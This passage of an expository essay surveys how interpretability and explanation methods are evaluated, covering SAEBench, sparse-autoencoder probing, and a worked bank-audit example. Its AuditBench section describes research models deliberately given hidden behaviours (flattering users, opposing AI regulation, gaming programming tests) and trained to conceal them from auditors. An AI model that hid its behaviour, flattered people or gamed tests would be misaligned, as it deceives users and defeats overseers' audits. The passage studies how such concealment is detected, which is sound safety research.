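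The pressure to use few latents can also make a latent miss some cases of its concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that is active on 95% of words beginning with S but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, which other latents have taken over. This is called feature absorption, and it tends to happen when one concept implies another. If every nurse in the training texts is a woman, the "nurse" latent can represent both facts, and the "woman" latent then responds to all women except nurses. An officer who uses the "woman" latent to find letters from women would miss those from nurses, and false negatives are the errors that matter most to her.

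### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench is a standard set of eight measures for sparse autoencoders:

| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with their reconstructions and see how well the language model still predicts the next token |
| Automated interpretability | Have one language model describe what activates a latent, and see whether a judge can use the description to pick out new texts that activate it |
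| Sparse probing | Predict a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, from one or a few latents |
| Feature absorption | Look for cases that a concept's main latents miss and other latents cover |
| RAVEL | Change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents to remove dangerous biological knowledge while keeping other knowledge |
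| Spurious correlation removal | Zero some latents to remove a bias from a classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Zero some latents to damage one classifier without damaging related ones |

All eight are functionally grounded, since no person takes part. Automated interpretability comes closest to a user study, because it resembles forward simulation with a language model as the participant. Its scores need a baseline. For each latent, the judge sees four texts that activate it and ten random ones. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time if none of the random texts activated the latent. In one of Chanin's tests, a trained autoencoder scored 79% and one with random weights scored 69%, so most of the trained autoencoder's score doesn't measure its quality.

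Spurious correlation removal is close to the compliance officer's concern. Researchers train a classifier to recognise a profession from texts in which profession and gender always go together, so the classifier may rely on gender. They then set the latents most associated with gender to zero. The score is the share of lost accuracy that this restores. If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time on balanced data, an unbiased one 90%, and the repaired one 75%, the score is 0.5.

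Targeted probe perturbation uses several classifiers, for example one for each of four professions. Researchers zero the latents that matter most to one classifier, the target, and measure how much accuracy each classifier loses. The score is the target's loss minus the average loss of the others. If the target loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 4 on average, the score is 0.16.

### Do better reconstructions bring better scores elsewhere?

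Most proposals for new autoencoders cite better reconstruction at the same sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this evidence can't be enough, because a dictionary of unlimited size could have a separate latent for every activation. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single latent while explaining nothing.

They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and compared the rankings. One type, Matryoshka, has nested dictionaries. For example, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must the first 8,192 and the full set. When few latents were active, Matryoshka ranked only fifth of the seven types on reconstruction, but in the usual range of sparsity it did best on five of the eight measures. The original type, ReLU, reconstructed activations worst, but it did best at recognising a concept from one latent when more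 than 200 latents were active. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability but made absorption worse for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains in the usual scores do not reliably improve practical performance. The rankings differ, but two of the five measures on which Matryoshka did best were spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. If those two are unreliable, some of the disagreement comes from bad measures and doesn't show that reconstruction predicts usefulness poorly. Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, later tested its measures in three ways.

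### Repeated runs on one autoencoder

In the simplest test, Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times, changing only the random choices within each measure, so any differences between the scores were noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two autoencoders, each scored once, must differ by about 3.93s to be significantly different at the usual 5% level.

The smallest score difference distinguishable in a single run was 0.008 for sparse probing with five latents on 113 tasks, where the score was 0.800. For spurious correlation removal with ten latents, the threshold was 0.031 and the score was 0.174. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, the threshold was 0.083 and the score was 0.094, so another method would need to score nearly twice as high to be distinguishable.

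An average score can be stable even when its components vary. RAVEL's main score is the average of two others, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. These two scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average had a standard deviation of only 0.001 because one rose when the other fell. A team that wanted to edit one fact and didn't mind some side effects would need the first score, which is much less stable than the average.

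Low noise also doesn't mean that a measure detects damage. Chanin took a working autoencoder and shuffled the directions in its decoder, so that each latent was paired with the wrong direction. Its scores on sparse probing and automated interpretability stayed practically the same, since these measures use only the encoder. Its scores on RAVEL and the two measures that zero latents fell sharply. A team that wants to change a model's behaviour through its latents therefore can't rely on sparse probing or automated interpretability to detect such damage, although they may be adequate for a team that only reads the latents.

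### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Chanin scored four very different autoencoders at 28 points during training on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction improved steadily, but scores on targeted probe perturbation fell for all four when the test zeroed 50 or more latents. Scores on spurious correlation removal, with the standard ten latents, fell for two. The larger of these two declines was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the period Chanin analysed.

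Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign of a bad measure. But the measure could still be right, because absorption lowers the training loss, and longer training could therefore make a concept harder to remove cleanly. Deciding between these explanations requires a model whose true features are known.

Chanin also trained four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed in one setting, the number of nested dictionaries used at each training step. This is the kind of comparison that researchers usually have to make. Each variant had three training runs with different random starting points. The variation in every score then has three sources, and the useful one is the difference between variants:

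share = V(variants) / [V(variants) + V(training runs) + V(snapshots)]

Only seven of the 34 scores had a share above 20%, a level that pure noise would reach less than once in 1,000 times. These seven overlap, since three measure how close the reconstruction is and two are the same probing test with one latent and with five. The other two are the number of latents that are ever active and RAVEL's average. The best autoencoder also depends on the score used. In all three sets of training runs, the variant with one nested dictionary per step did best on the reconstruction scores, while the variant with two did best on five-latent probing.

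For spurious correlation removal with ten latents, the share was 9%, and a different variant came first in each set of runs. If a researcher had trained each variant only once, the winner would have depended on the random starting point.

The measures ranked the autoencoders much more consistently when the autoencoders were very different. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 among the four types in the long training runs, but only 0.08 among the four similar variants. Even the versions of sparse probing that use one latent and ten had a correlation of −0.4 with each other. Individual correlations mean little with only four items to rank. But the averages are consistent with the results for feature attributions, where a deletion score could separate sensible highlights from random words but could not rank the best three methods.

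### Models whose true features are known

The last test used an artificial model with 16,384 known features. Each activation was the sum of some features' directions, and some features could occur only when a broader one did, to imitate the hierarchies in real concepts. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each, so each should learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. Because the features were known, Chanin could measure each autoencoder's true quality by how closely its latents' directions matched those of the features, then correlate this quality with the benchmark scores.

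The table gives the rank correlations. Sparse probing used 1, 4 and 16 latents, and the other two measures zeroed 10, 100 and 500 latents. The rows for features outside the dictionary are controls, so their correlations should be near zero.

| Measure | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, features in the dictionary | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, features outside it | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
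| Targeted probe perturbation, features in the dictionary | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, features outside it | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing performs best, but its scores can reach a ceiling that hides differences in quality. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder recognised single features more than 99% of the time, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Targeted probe perturbation tracked quality more closely for features the autoencoders had no room for than for those they should have learned, so it was probably measuring something other than quality.

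Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable when zeroing ten latents, although 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than a perfect one Chanin built from the true features. With 500 latents, better autoencoders scored worse, possibly because a good autoencoder concentrates a concept in one or two latents, so zeroing hundreds also removes information the classifier needs. This would also explain why the score falls during training. If so, letting the number of zeroed latents vary between autoencoders might fix the test.

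Chanin repeated the test on three other artificial models, whose features occurred more often, occurred less often, or varied more in strength. The correlation for spurious correlation removal with ten latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin takes this as a sign of fragility, but each result comes from only five trained autoencoders, and a rank correlation over five items has a standard deviation of 0.5 even when there is no relationship. When Chanin included the perfect autoencoder and some deliberately broken ones, targeted probe perturbation correlated better with true quality on the three other models (0.65 to 0.77) than on the main one (0.18). Including such extreme cases makes a high correlation easier to get, but the measure's failure may be partly due to a peculiarity of the main model.

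Chanin recommends abandoning both measures and considers sparse probing on the 113 tasks the most reliable of those tested. This is sound advice for anyone who needs to rank autoencoders today. But the artificial models couldn't be used to test automated interpretability or RAVEL, which need real language. They also show only whether a score tracks how well an autoencoder recovers true features. Finding out whether recovering those features helps people do a job requires a comparison with how they would do it otherwise.

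### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

The 113 tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which focuses on probing, something people already do with activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to detect a property of the text, such as whether a headline made the front page. Researchers have used probes to look for signs of unsafe behaviour. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses latents should need fewer examples and be harder to mislead than one that uses raw activations.

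Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who already has five standard methods, including logistic regression, and now adds probes built on latents. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that performs best on validation data, and the experiment measures that method's performance on separate test data. Like incremental utility, this measures only what the new tool adds. With plenty of data, the practitioner picked a latent probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Evidently, some latent probes beat the standard methods on validation data but not on test data.

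The researchers then tried conditions that ought to favour latents. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or mislabelled up to half the examples. Latents brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these. Ordinary logistic regression usually did better than latents on eight further tasks in which the text changed after training.

One of these failures involved a latent described as detecting "mentions of living rooms". It separated English sentences with and without the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, it scored 0.64. The latent responds to the English words, so its description was accurate for the texts that produced it but misleading elsewhere. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case in which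 a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Feature attributions also change with the data, as the loan applicant's did at the bank's second branch. But an attribution describes one decision, while a latent's name is a general claim that people will reuse on new texts.

The results depended on the choice of baseline. In the main comparison, probes on autoencoder latents beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when Kantamneni and colleagues made the comparison unfair by letting the latent probes read the whole text and the baselines only its last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use the whole text too. The researchers suspect that an earlier report found a small advantage for latents because it used a weak baseline or only one dataset. SAEBench also uses a weak baseline, a probe that reads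 a few raw numbers from the activation. All its autoencoders easily beat this probe, but nobody would choose it in practice.

Kantamneni and colleagues also came close to directly testing whether improvements on benchmarks carry over to practical use. They compared eight types of autoencoder released between October 2023 and December 2024, most of them promoted for better reconstruction. The newer types made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

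Results for other tasks are similar. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output, for example to make it write about a certain topic. According to Chanin, latents did worse on AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, than either prompting the model or using a direction obtained by subtracting the average activation of texts without a concept from that of texts with it. Google DeepMind reported a negative result on a safety-related probing task in 2025 and, according to the report's title, was giving such research lower priority. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat autoencoders on several SAEBench tasks. On RAVEL, a method trained with labels scored 0.87, while a large public autoencoder scored 0.71 in Chanin's runs.

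### The case for sparse autoencoders

Kantamneni and colleagues also list successes, however, in which latents helped to remove bias from a classifier and to find undesirable features in a model that had learned human preferences. According to Lee and colleagues, Sieve, a set of autoencoders trained on computer code, improved a model's handling of regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Kantamneni and colleagues describe what seems to be the same work as preventing the model from writing regular expressions, and report that it beat the baselines when labelled data was scarce. They caution that each of these studies examines a single example and that the baselines varied in rigour.

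Latents also helped researchers find real faults in datasets. In a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent often conflicted with the "grammatical" label. Based on a vote by three language models on 1,000 of the sentences, about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. In another dataset, a latent that responded to punctuation led the researchers to notice that text written by AI usually ended with a full stop and text written by people with a space. The researchers found both faults through latents, but later saw that they could have found them with logistic regression. Public libraries of named latents make this kind of search quick.

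Defenders of autoencoders can reasonably object that probing is the wrong test. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a list of the model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage. A probe also needs examples of something its user already wants to detect. An autoencoder provides thousands of candidate concepts, which should matter most to someone who doesn't know what to look for, such as an auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden fault.

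### Finding a hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for this kind of audit. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering its user or criticising any regulation of AI. The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations and the other half on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained every model not to disclose its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

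The auditor was a language-model agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) that could chat with the suspect model and use tools. After investigating, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. It ran 16 times on each model with each tool. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of the tools.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
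| Continuing raw text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

None of the best three tools looks inside the model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they did help reveal one behaviour, opposition to AI regulation. On models trained with documents and the milder method, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 when it also had latents. The latents were related to regulation and criticism of government, and the agent asked follow-up questions about these topics. Latents can therefore help someone who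 doesn't know what to look for, but two of the best three tools, both cheaper, found the behaviour in 15 runs each.

### Tools that score well alone

Running the agent takes a lot of compute, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using two scores that require less. For the first, they gave a tool's output to a language model and immediately asked it for ten guesses. For the second, a judge who had been told the hidden behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. They found that tools that supply good evidence do not always help the agent, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap.

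They give three reasons for this. The agent may not use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that let it continue raw text, it never tried to, although the technique worked very well once a second model wrote the prompts. The technique's success rate was 58% with help in using it and about 35% without. A misleading tool can also keep agents from doing better work. Agents that read the summaries of test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half pursued suspicions from the summaries that agents with plain chat hardly ever had.

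The remaining reason is that recognising evidence is easier than working out what it means. For example, one hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. One of the latents was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A judge who knows the hidden behaviour can see that this latent is relevant, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

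A score based on good evidence can also ignore bad evidence. The researchers counted a tool as informative if at least 10% of its outputs were strong evidence. With 50 outputs, five good ones are enough, even if the other 45 point to different conclusions. They also used the judge to choose how strongly to alter the models to make their answers more honest. When the agent used this tool, its success rate fell by 13 percentage points, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them. False positives harm the auditor, as they do the rejected loan applicant, but the score didn't count them.

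The gap resembles the one between simulated users and people in research on attributions. SimEvals, which trains a computer to answer the user's question from the explanation, also tests whether the explanation contains the needed information. People may still fail to extract it. In AuditBench, the user is an AI agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. The agent used, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when the study appeared, so the ranking of tools could change with a stronger auditor.

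The results also depended heavily on how the suspect models had been trained. With automatic prompts, continuing raw text exposed 87% of the behaviours in models trained on documents with the milder method. In models trained on conversations with the stronger method, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Taken together, tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on those trained with the stronger method. Someone choosing tools from a benchmark with only the easiest models would therefore have picked ones that make harder audits worse. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind future models will resemble. They add that all their models may be unusually easy to audit, because they implanted each behaviour deliberately and narrow training leaves clear traces in the activations.

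### Explanations that a model writes about itself

Language models can also generate written explanations of their own behaviour when prompted, which a loan-scoring formula cannot do. These self-explanations are easy to read, but nothing guarantees that they describe the process that produced the behaviour.

In AuditBench, the last stage of training made the models' self-explanations less faithful but left their hidden behaviour largely in place. Before that stage, many of the models described the behaviour when questioned. Afterwards they did so far less often, although they still showed it more strongly than the original model. The attempt to make answers more honest produced the opposite error, with models admitting to faults they did not have. A company that trained its model to give reassuring answers about itself could unintentionally make its self-explanations less faithful, so a team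 should test them again after every round of training.

Reading a model's explanation of its own behavior can't show whether the explanation is true, but counterfactual simulation can test it. A person or a second language model reads the explanation and predicts how the first model will respond to changed inputs. As in automated interpretability, these predictions need to be compared with predictions made without the explanation. Suppose a model flatters its users in 90% of its replies. Someone who reads "I sometimes flatter people" and always predicts flattery will be right 90% of the time, but so will someone who has seen a few replies and no explanation. The explanation is useful only if it helps people predict which replies won't be flattering, so the test should include enough of those replies to measure this.

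## How should a team choose and test properties for a new application?

A team can't look up which property its users need, but it can narrow the choice in stages and save the expensive study with people for the few candidates that remain:

1. Write down the decision, the information it requires and the cost of each error.
2. Record the task factors.
3. List a few candidate properties with exact formulas.
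4. Discard formulas that give unreliable scores.
5. Use simulation to remove explanations that lack the necessary information.
6. Test the rest on real users, against the data alone, the prediction alone and a placebo.
7. Keep a property only if its effect holds for a task or user group that played no part in choosing it.

Suppose the bank buys its loan model from a supplier. During a trial period, the bank can query the model as often as it likes, but afterwards it will receive only a score and an explanation for each applicant. The compliance officer has to pick out the files where the applicant's sex affected the score and investigate them. All the costs and results for the bank in this section are invented.

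### What the officer needs to know

If the officer closes a file that she should have investigated, the bank loses $5,000 on average. A needless investigation costs $200. She should therefore investigate whenever the chance of a breach is above 200 / 5,200, or about 4%. If sex affects 10% of files, an officer who knows nothing else should investigate all of them, which costs an average of $180 per file in needless work. An explanation helps her mainly by letting her close files safely.

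*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) makes her question precise. It calls a pair of inputs that differ only in one feature responsive if the model's predictions for them differ, and it calls the model sensitive to that feature if any responsive pair exists. The bank still has to decide whether "prediction" means the score or the decision to lend. Under the first loan model, recording the woman who scored 104 as a man raises her score to 105, which is still below the 110 she needs, so the pair is responsive only if the prediction is the score. Since the law in this example forbids any use of sex, the bank should compare scores.

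A team can test pairs without using explanations. If 1% of pairs are responsive, 300 random pairs have a 95% chance of including at least one. Some explanations would make the search much shorter. Yadav and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, one counterfactual explanation (the nearest input with the opposite prediction) is enough, because it differs from the original in every feature the classifier uses. Anchors, which describe a region where the prediction stays the same, may in the worst case provide no more help than predictions alone, though typical anchors did save queries in experiments.

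If the bank could keep querying the model, it should show the officer what happens when the recorded sex changes, and she would need no further explanation. If it can query the model only during a limited trial, it can use the results to check the explanations she will have to rely on later.

The team then records the officer's circumstances. She has ten minutes per file, legal training and no knowledge of machine learning, and she knows which attribute to look for. Knowing what to look for can affect whether an explanation helps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to judge image classifiers, some of which relied on an irrelevant clue. None of the three kinds of explanation tested helped participants who had not been warned about the clue. Among those who had, only explanations based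 on named concepts helped, and only when the clue was visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown clues after all. Either way, a result for an officer with a list of forbidden attributes may not hold for one who is looking for any kind of fault.

### From average faithfulness to a miss rate

A team can find candidates in the 41 groups of measures that Dembinsky and colleagues compiled and in surveys of users. When Liao and colleagues combined the ratings of experts and lay users, faithfulness ranked first for auditing a model (4.66 out of 5). Translucence, which means that an explanation makes its own limits clear, ranked second (4.36), and compactness ranked second from last.

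Average faithfulness would be a poor choice for the officer, though. For the model 3a + b + 0.1c, it favoured (3, 1, 0), the explanation that leaves out the protected attribute. The team can measure her problem directly:

miss rate = affected files whose explanation omits sex / all affected files

A file is affected if changing the recorded sex changes the score by more than rounding error. An explanation omits sex if the officer's screen doesn't show it, even if the supplier's software calculated a small attribution for sex and rounded it to zero. The miss rate is 100% for (3, 1, 0) and 0% for the alternative, (2.5, 1, 0.1).

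In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) give a more general reason to count failures instead of averaging errors. An average can't distinguish a method that is terrible for a few people from one that is slightly inaccurate for everyone. They choose a tolerable error and report the share of cases that exceed it. If one method is completely wrong for 5% of applicants and perfect for the rest, and another has an error of 5% for everyone, both have an average error of 5%. But with a tolerance of 20%, the first fails for 5% of applicants and the second for none.

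A supplier could get a perfect miss rate by listing sex on every file, so the team needs a second formula:

false-alarm rate = unaffected files whose explanation lists sex / all unaffected files

Adebayo and colleagues also measured detection and false alarms separately and found that feature attributions tend to suggest that a model relies on a clue when it doesn't. The third candidate is the number of features on the screen, because the officer has little time.

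### Removing weak measures and weak explanations

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) takes its reliability checks from psychological testing. It repeats measurements and compares results across different parts of the data and different raters. The bank can also compare its rates on two halves of the files. It should be wary of any measure that depends on a few colleagues' opinions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), about 24 people rated each explanation, but individual raters agreed little, and even the average ratings were only modestly reliable.

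If the trial includes too few affected files to estimate a miss rate, the team can train its own models that use sex to different degrees, much as Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on images with planted clues. They tested each classifier before using it by adding the clues to other images. They treated a classifier as reliant on a clue if adding it moved more than 85% of those images into the expected class, and as normal if less than 10% moved for every clue.

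The team can then compare the explanations with random ones. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can be misleading on texts from a new domain, and recommends scoring random attributions alongside the real ones. The officer can compare her two rates with those of a random list. If an explanation lists five of 20 features at random, it omits sex from 75% of affected files and lists it on 25% of unaffected ones. For a random list of any length, the two rates add up to 100%. A method with a miss rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40% is therefore no more useful to her than a random list, even though it lists sex on 40% of the affected files.

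The team can then test the remaining explanations in a simulation like SimEvals. To imitate the officer's ten minutes, it can limit how many features the program reads. It can then drop any explanation from which the program can't learn the answer.

### The study with officers

Officers now judge files with the applicant's data alone, with the score added, and with the score plus either a placebo explanation or one of the surviving explanations. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) also compared real explanations with a control explanation, in tests with 1,150 people.

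A team can make a convincing placebo by showing the explanation of a different case. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants read written explanations of a model's predictions and judged how large the model's error was. They were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with one from another case. These differences were not significant. Average confidence was slightly higher with either kind of explanation than without one, though the increase with the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance.

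The outcome for the bank is the cost per file, counting $5,000 for each missed breach and $200 for each needless investigation. A checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends running a small pilot and registering the study publicly in advance, so that researchers can't search for a favourable result afterwards.

With 500 files per condition, only about 50 would be affected. If officers miss 30% of those, the difference in cost between two conditions has a margin of error of about $90 per file. The bank could reduce the margin to about $40 by using a test set in which half the files are affected, then weighting the results back to 10%. But an officer who finds a breach in every second file may search differently than she does at work, so the bank should also run some sessions with the normal mix.

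### Holding out whole applications

A team that chooses a property from the results of this study can't confirm it with more files from the same study, because those files share the same model, screen and group of officers as the ones it used to choose. Research on other kinds of machine learning solves this by leaving out a whole dataset at a time. For example, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trains a malicious-prompt detector on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset.

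For explanations, the unit to leave out is an application, with its own model, users and task. The team fits its selection rule on the other applications, uses the rule to choose an explanation for the one it left out, and records the regret there:

average regret = (1/K) Σ [best saving in i − saving of the explanation chosen for i]

The sum runs over the K applications, and the rule for application i must not use any results from i.

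Suppose the bank has run its study in four audits with three explanation methods. Each cell in this illustrative table gives the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the saving per file compared with showing the score alone.

| Audit | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 10%, 15%, $80 | 25%, 5%, $60 | 5%, 35%, $30 |
| Credit cards | 20%, 10%, $50 | 10%, 15%, $90 | 5%, 30%, $20 |
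| Insurance | 15%, 30%, $10 | 20%, 15%, $70 | 30%, 5%, $40 |
| Hiring | 15%, 15%, $50 | 25%, 10%, $40 | 5%, 25%, $80 |

The proposed rule picks the explanation with the lowest miss rate among those whose false-alarm rate is within a limit. The team can set the limit at 10% or 20%, or use no limit. To test the rule on hiring, the team first fits the limit on the other three audits. The total regret on those three is $90 with a 10% limit, zero with a 20% limit and $180 with no limit, so the team chooses 20%. In hiring, this limit excludes method C, and the rule picks method A. Method A saves $50, but C would have saved $80, so the regret is $30, even though the same limit gave zero regret on the audits used to fit it.

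The limit also comes out at 20% when the team leaves out each of the other audits. The regrets are then:

| Rule | Loans | Credit cards | Insurance | Hiring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate with a limit on false alarms | $0 | $0 | $0 | $30 | $7.50 |
| Miss rate alone | $50 | $70 | $60 | $0 | $45 |
| False-alarm rate alone | $20 | $40 | $30 | $40 | $32.50 |
| Always method B | $20 | $0 | $0 | $40 | $15 |
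| No explanation | $80 | $90 | $70 | $80 | $80 |

Method B is the fair choice for "always use the same method" because, whichever audit the team leaves out, it has the highest average saving on the other three.

The two properties together do much better than either alone. But the two-property rule saves only $7.50 more per file than method B across four audits, and each audit's savings have a margin of error of at least $40. A bank with these results should use method B everywhere and treat the two-property rule as a hypothesis to test in its next audit. If the bank had looked only at loans, it would have chosen method A and confirmed that choice on new loan files, even though method A saves $60 less than method B in insurance.

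Most teams have only one application, but they can still hold out the staff of another office, or a second forbidden attribute such as age, for testing. If the effect of the miss rate disappears there, the team should drop the miss rate as a general criterion, even if the explanation they selected with it remains useful to the first group. If the effect persists, the team has evidence only that it carries over to that kind of change.

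### Evaluation Cards

Another team can reuse the bank's miss rate only if it knows exactly what the bank measured. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form for any study that introduces a measure of explanation quality. (A separate proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), covers the reporting of AI evaluations in general.) The form has four parts:

- **Identity:** the measure's name, the properties it is meant to capture, and whether the evaluation is functionally-grounded, human-grounded or application-grounded.
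- **Scope:** the type of model and data, whether the explanations are local or global, and every assumption.
- **Validation:** whether code is available, evidence of stability and sensitivity, known failures, and "gaming risk", meaning how a method could score well without improving the property.
- **Relationships and limitations:** how the measure relates to others, what to do if they disagree, and where not to use it.

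On the bank's card, the main assumption would be that sex is a recorded input. A known failure would be a model that infers sex from a first name, because changing the recorded sex would then not change the model's output. The gaming risk is that an explanation could list sex on every file.

If measures conflict, authors have to state which property they put first for the intended use, and why. The bank might put the miss rate ahead of the false-alarm rate because a missed breach costs 25 times as much as a needless investigation. Stating the priority lets readers see the choice but doesn't show that it is right. In the table above, choosing by miss rate alone had the highest regret of any rule that used an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting the disagreements, which would let readers with different costs choose differently.

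The card has no field for the formula or for whether a high score is good. A team that adopts it should add both, because they can differ between versions of the same test. Gipiškis and Kurasova's example card for the deletion test treats a high score as good, while in the common version of the test a smaller area under the curve is better.

Gipiškis and Kurasova argue that cards would make studies easier to compare, but they report no test of whether cards lead to better choices. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) also lists informed decision-making as a benefit of a similar card for explanation methods. To test this directly, researchers could give several teams the same candidate explanations, give cards to only some teams, and compare the regret of the teams' choices.

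### What to log and when to test again

For every review, the system used for *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* logged the reviewer's background, decision and confidence, the time, the case data, the model's prediction and the version of the explanation. The bank should log the same items, along with the model version, the screen layout and whether the officer opened the explanation.

The bank can't find missed breaches even with a complete log, because nobody investigates a closed file. It therefore needs the right to query the supplier's model periodically. If it changes the recorded sex on 300 randomly chosen closed files and no score changes, it can be 95% confident that recorded sex affected the scores of fewer than about 1% of closed files. It can also hide the explanation on a random 5% of files to check whether explanations still improve decisions once the officers are used to them. *Rethinking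 XAI Evaluation* acknowledges that its controlled experiments couldn't capture these long-term effects.

Without these queries, the bank could hardly verify the explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study auditors who see only decisions and explanations. To check an explanation of the model's behaviour near one applicant, an auditor needs other applicants in the same region, and with many features such regions are tiny. If a region covers half the population on each of 20 independent features, it contains about one applicant in a million. Their result applies to LIME, anchors and gradient-based explanations but not to SHAP, which doesn't specify a region.

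Four kinds of change call for new tests:

| Change | Check at once | Run a new user study if |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Miss and false-alarm rates, using new queries | Either rate leaves the range that the officers' study covered |
| Users | Officers' errors on the queried files | The new group makes more errors or reads explanations less often |
| Interface | Both rates, counting only what is visible | The change affects what officers read or in what order |
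| Case mix | Both rates on recent files | Affected files become much rarer or more common, or a new type of applicant appears |

Retraining a model can change its explanations even if the data stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes a credit model in which postcode, a stand-in for race, is correlated with income. Postcode might be the third most important feature in one version of the model and the eighth after retraining with a different random seed, which would reverse an auditor's conclusion. The paper recommends averaging the explanations of several trained models. The average shows more reliably how such models usually behave, but the officer is responsible for the one model the bank uses, so she needs fresh results for that model.

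Changing the interface can be just as harmful. If the supplier shortens its chart from 20 bars to four, the bar for sex may disappear even though the calculated attributions stay the same.

A bank can also monitor the attributions automatically to catch changes in the case mix. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares the attributions that protected and unprotected groups receive. In experiments with synthetic data, this comparison detected unequal treatment by the model, and it doesn't require waiting to see which loans default. But a monitor that relies on the supplier's explanations will miss whatever they omit, so it can't replace the queries.

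### When to stop early, and when to show nothing

Developers who are debugging their own model can often stop at functionally-grounded evaluation. If an attribution suggests that a loan model relies on the application's file number, a developer can remove the number, retrain the model and see what changes. The test takes an hour and its result doesn't depend on whether the explanation was persuasive, so a false alarm wastes little time. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* criticizes the standard measures but recommends them as debugging tools.

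This argument depends on the developer having a specific suspicion to test. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations without a warning did not help the group find the planted clues, even though about half the participants had trained a model. A team that wants developers to discover unexpected faults should therefore plant some and test whether the developers find them.

It is better to show no explanation if the team can get a direct answer, as when the bank can change the recorded sex and see whether the prediction changes, or if users do equally well with the prediction alone in a study large enough to have detected a worthwhile benefit. In the second case, the explanation only takes time and may make people more confident in wrong decisions. If officers are paid $60 an hour and spend two minutes on each explanation, it has to save more than $2 per file to be worth showing.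 A law may still entitle the applicant to an explanation, even if it doesn't help the officer decide.
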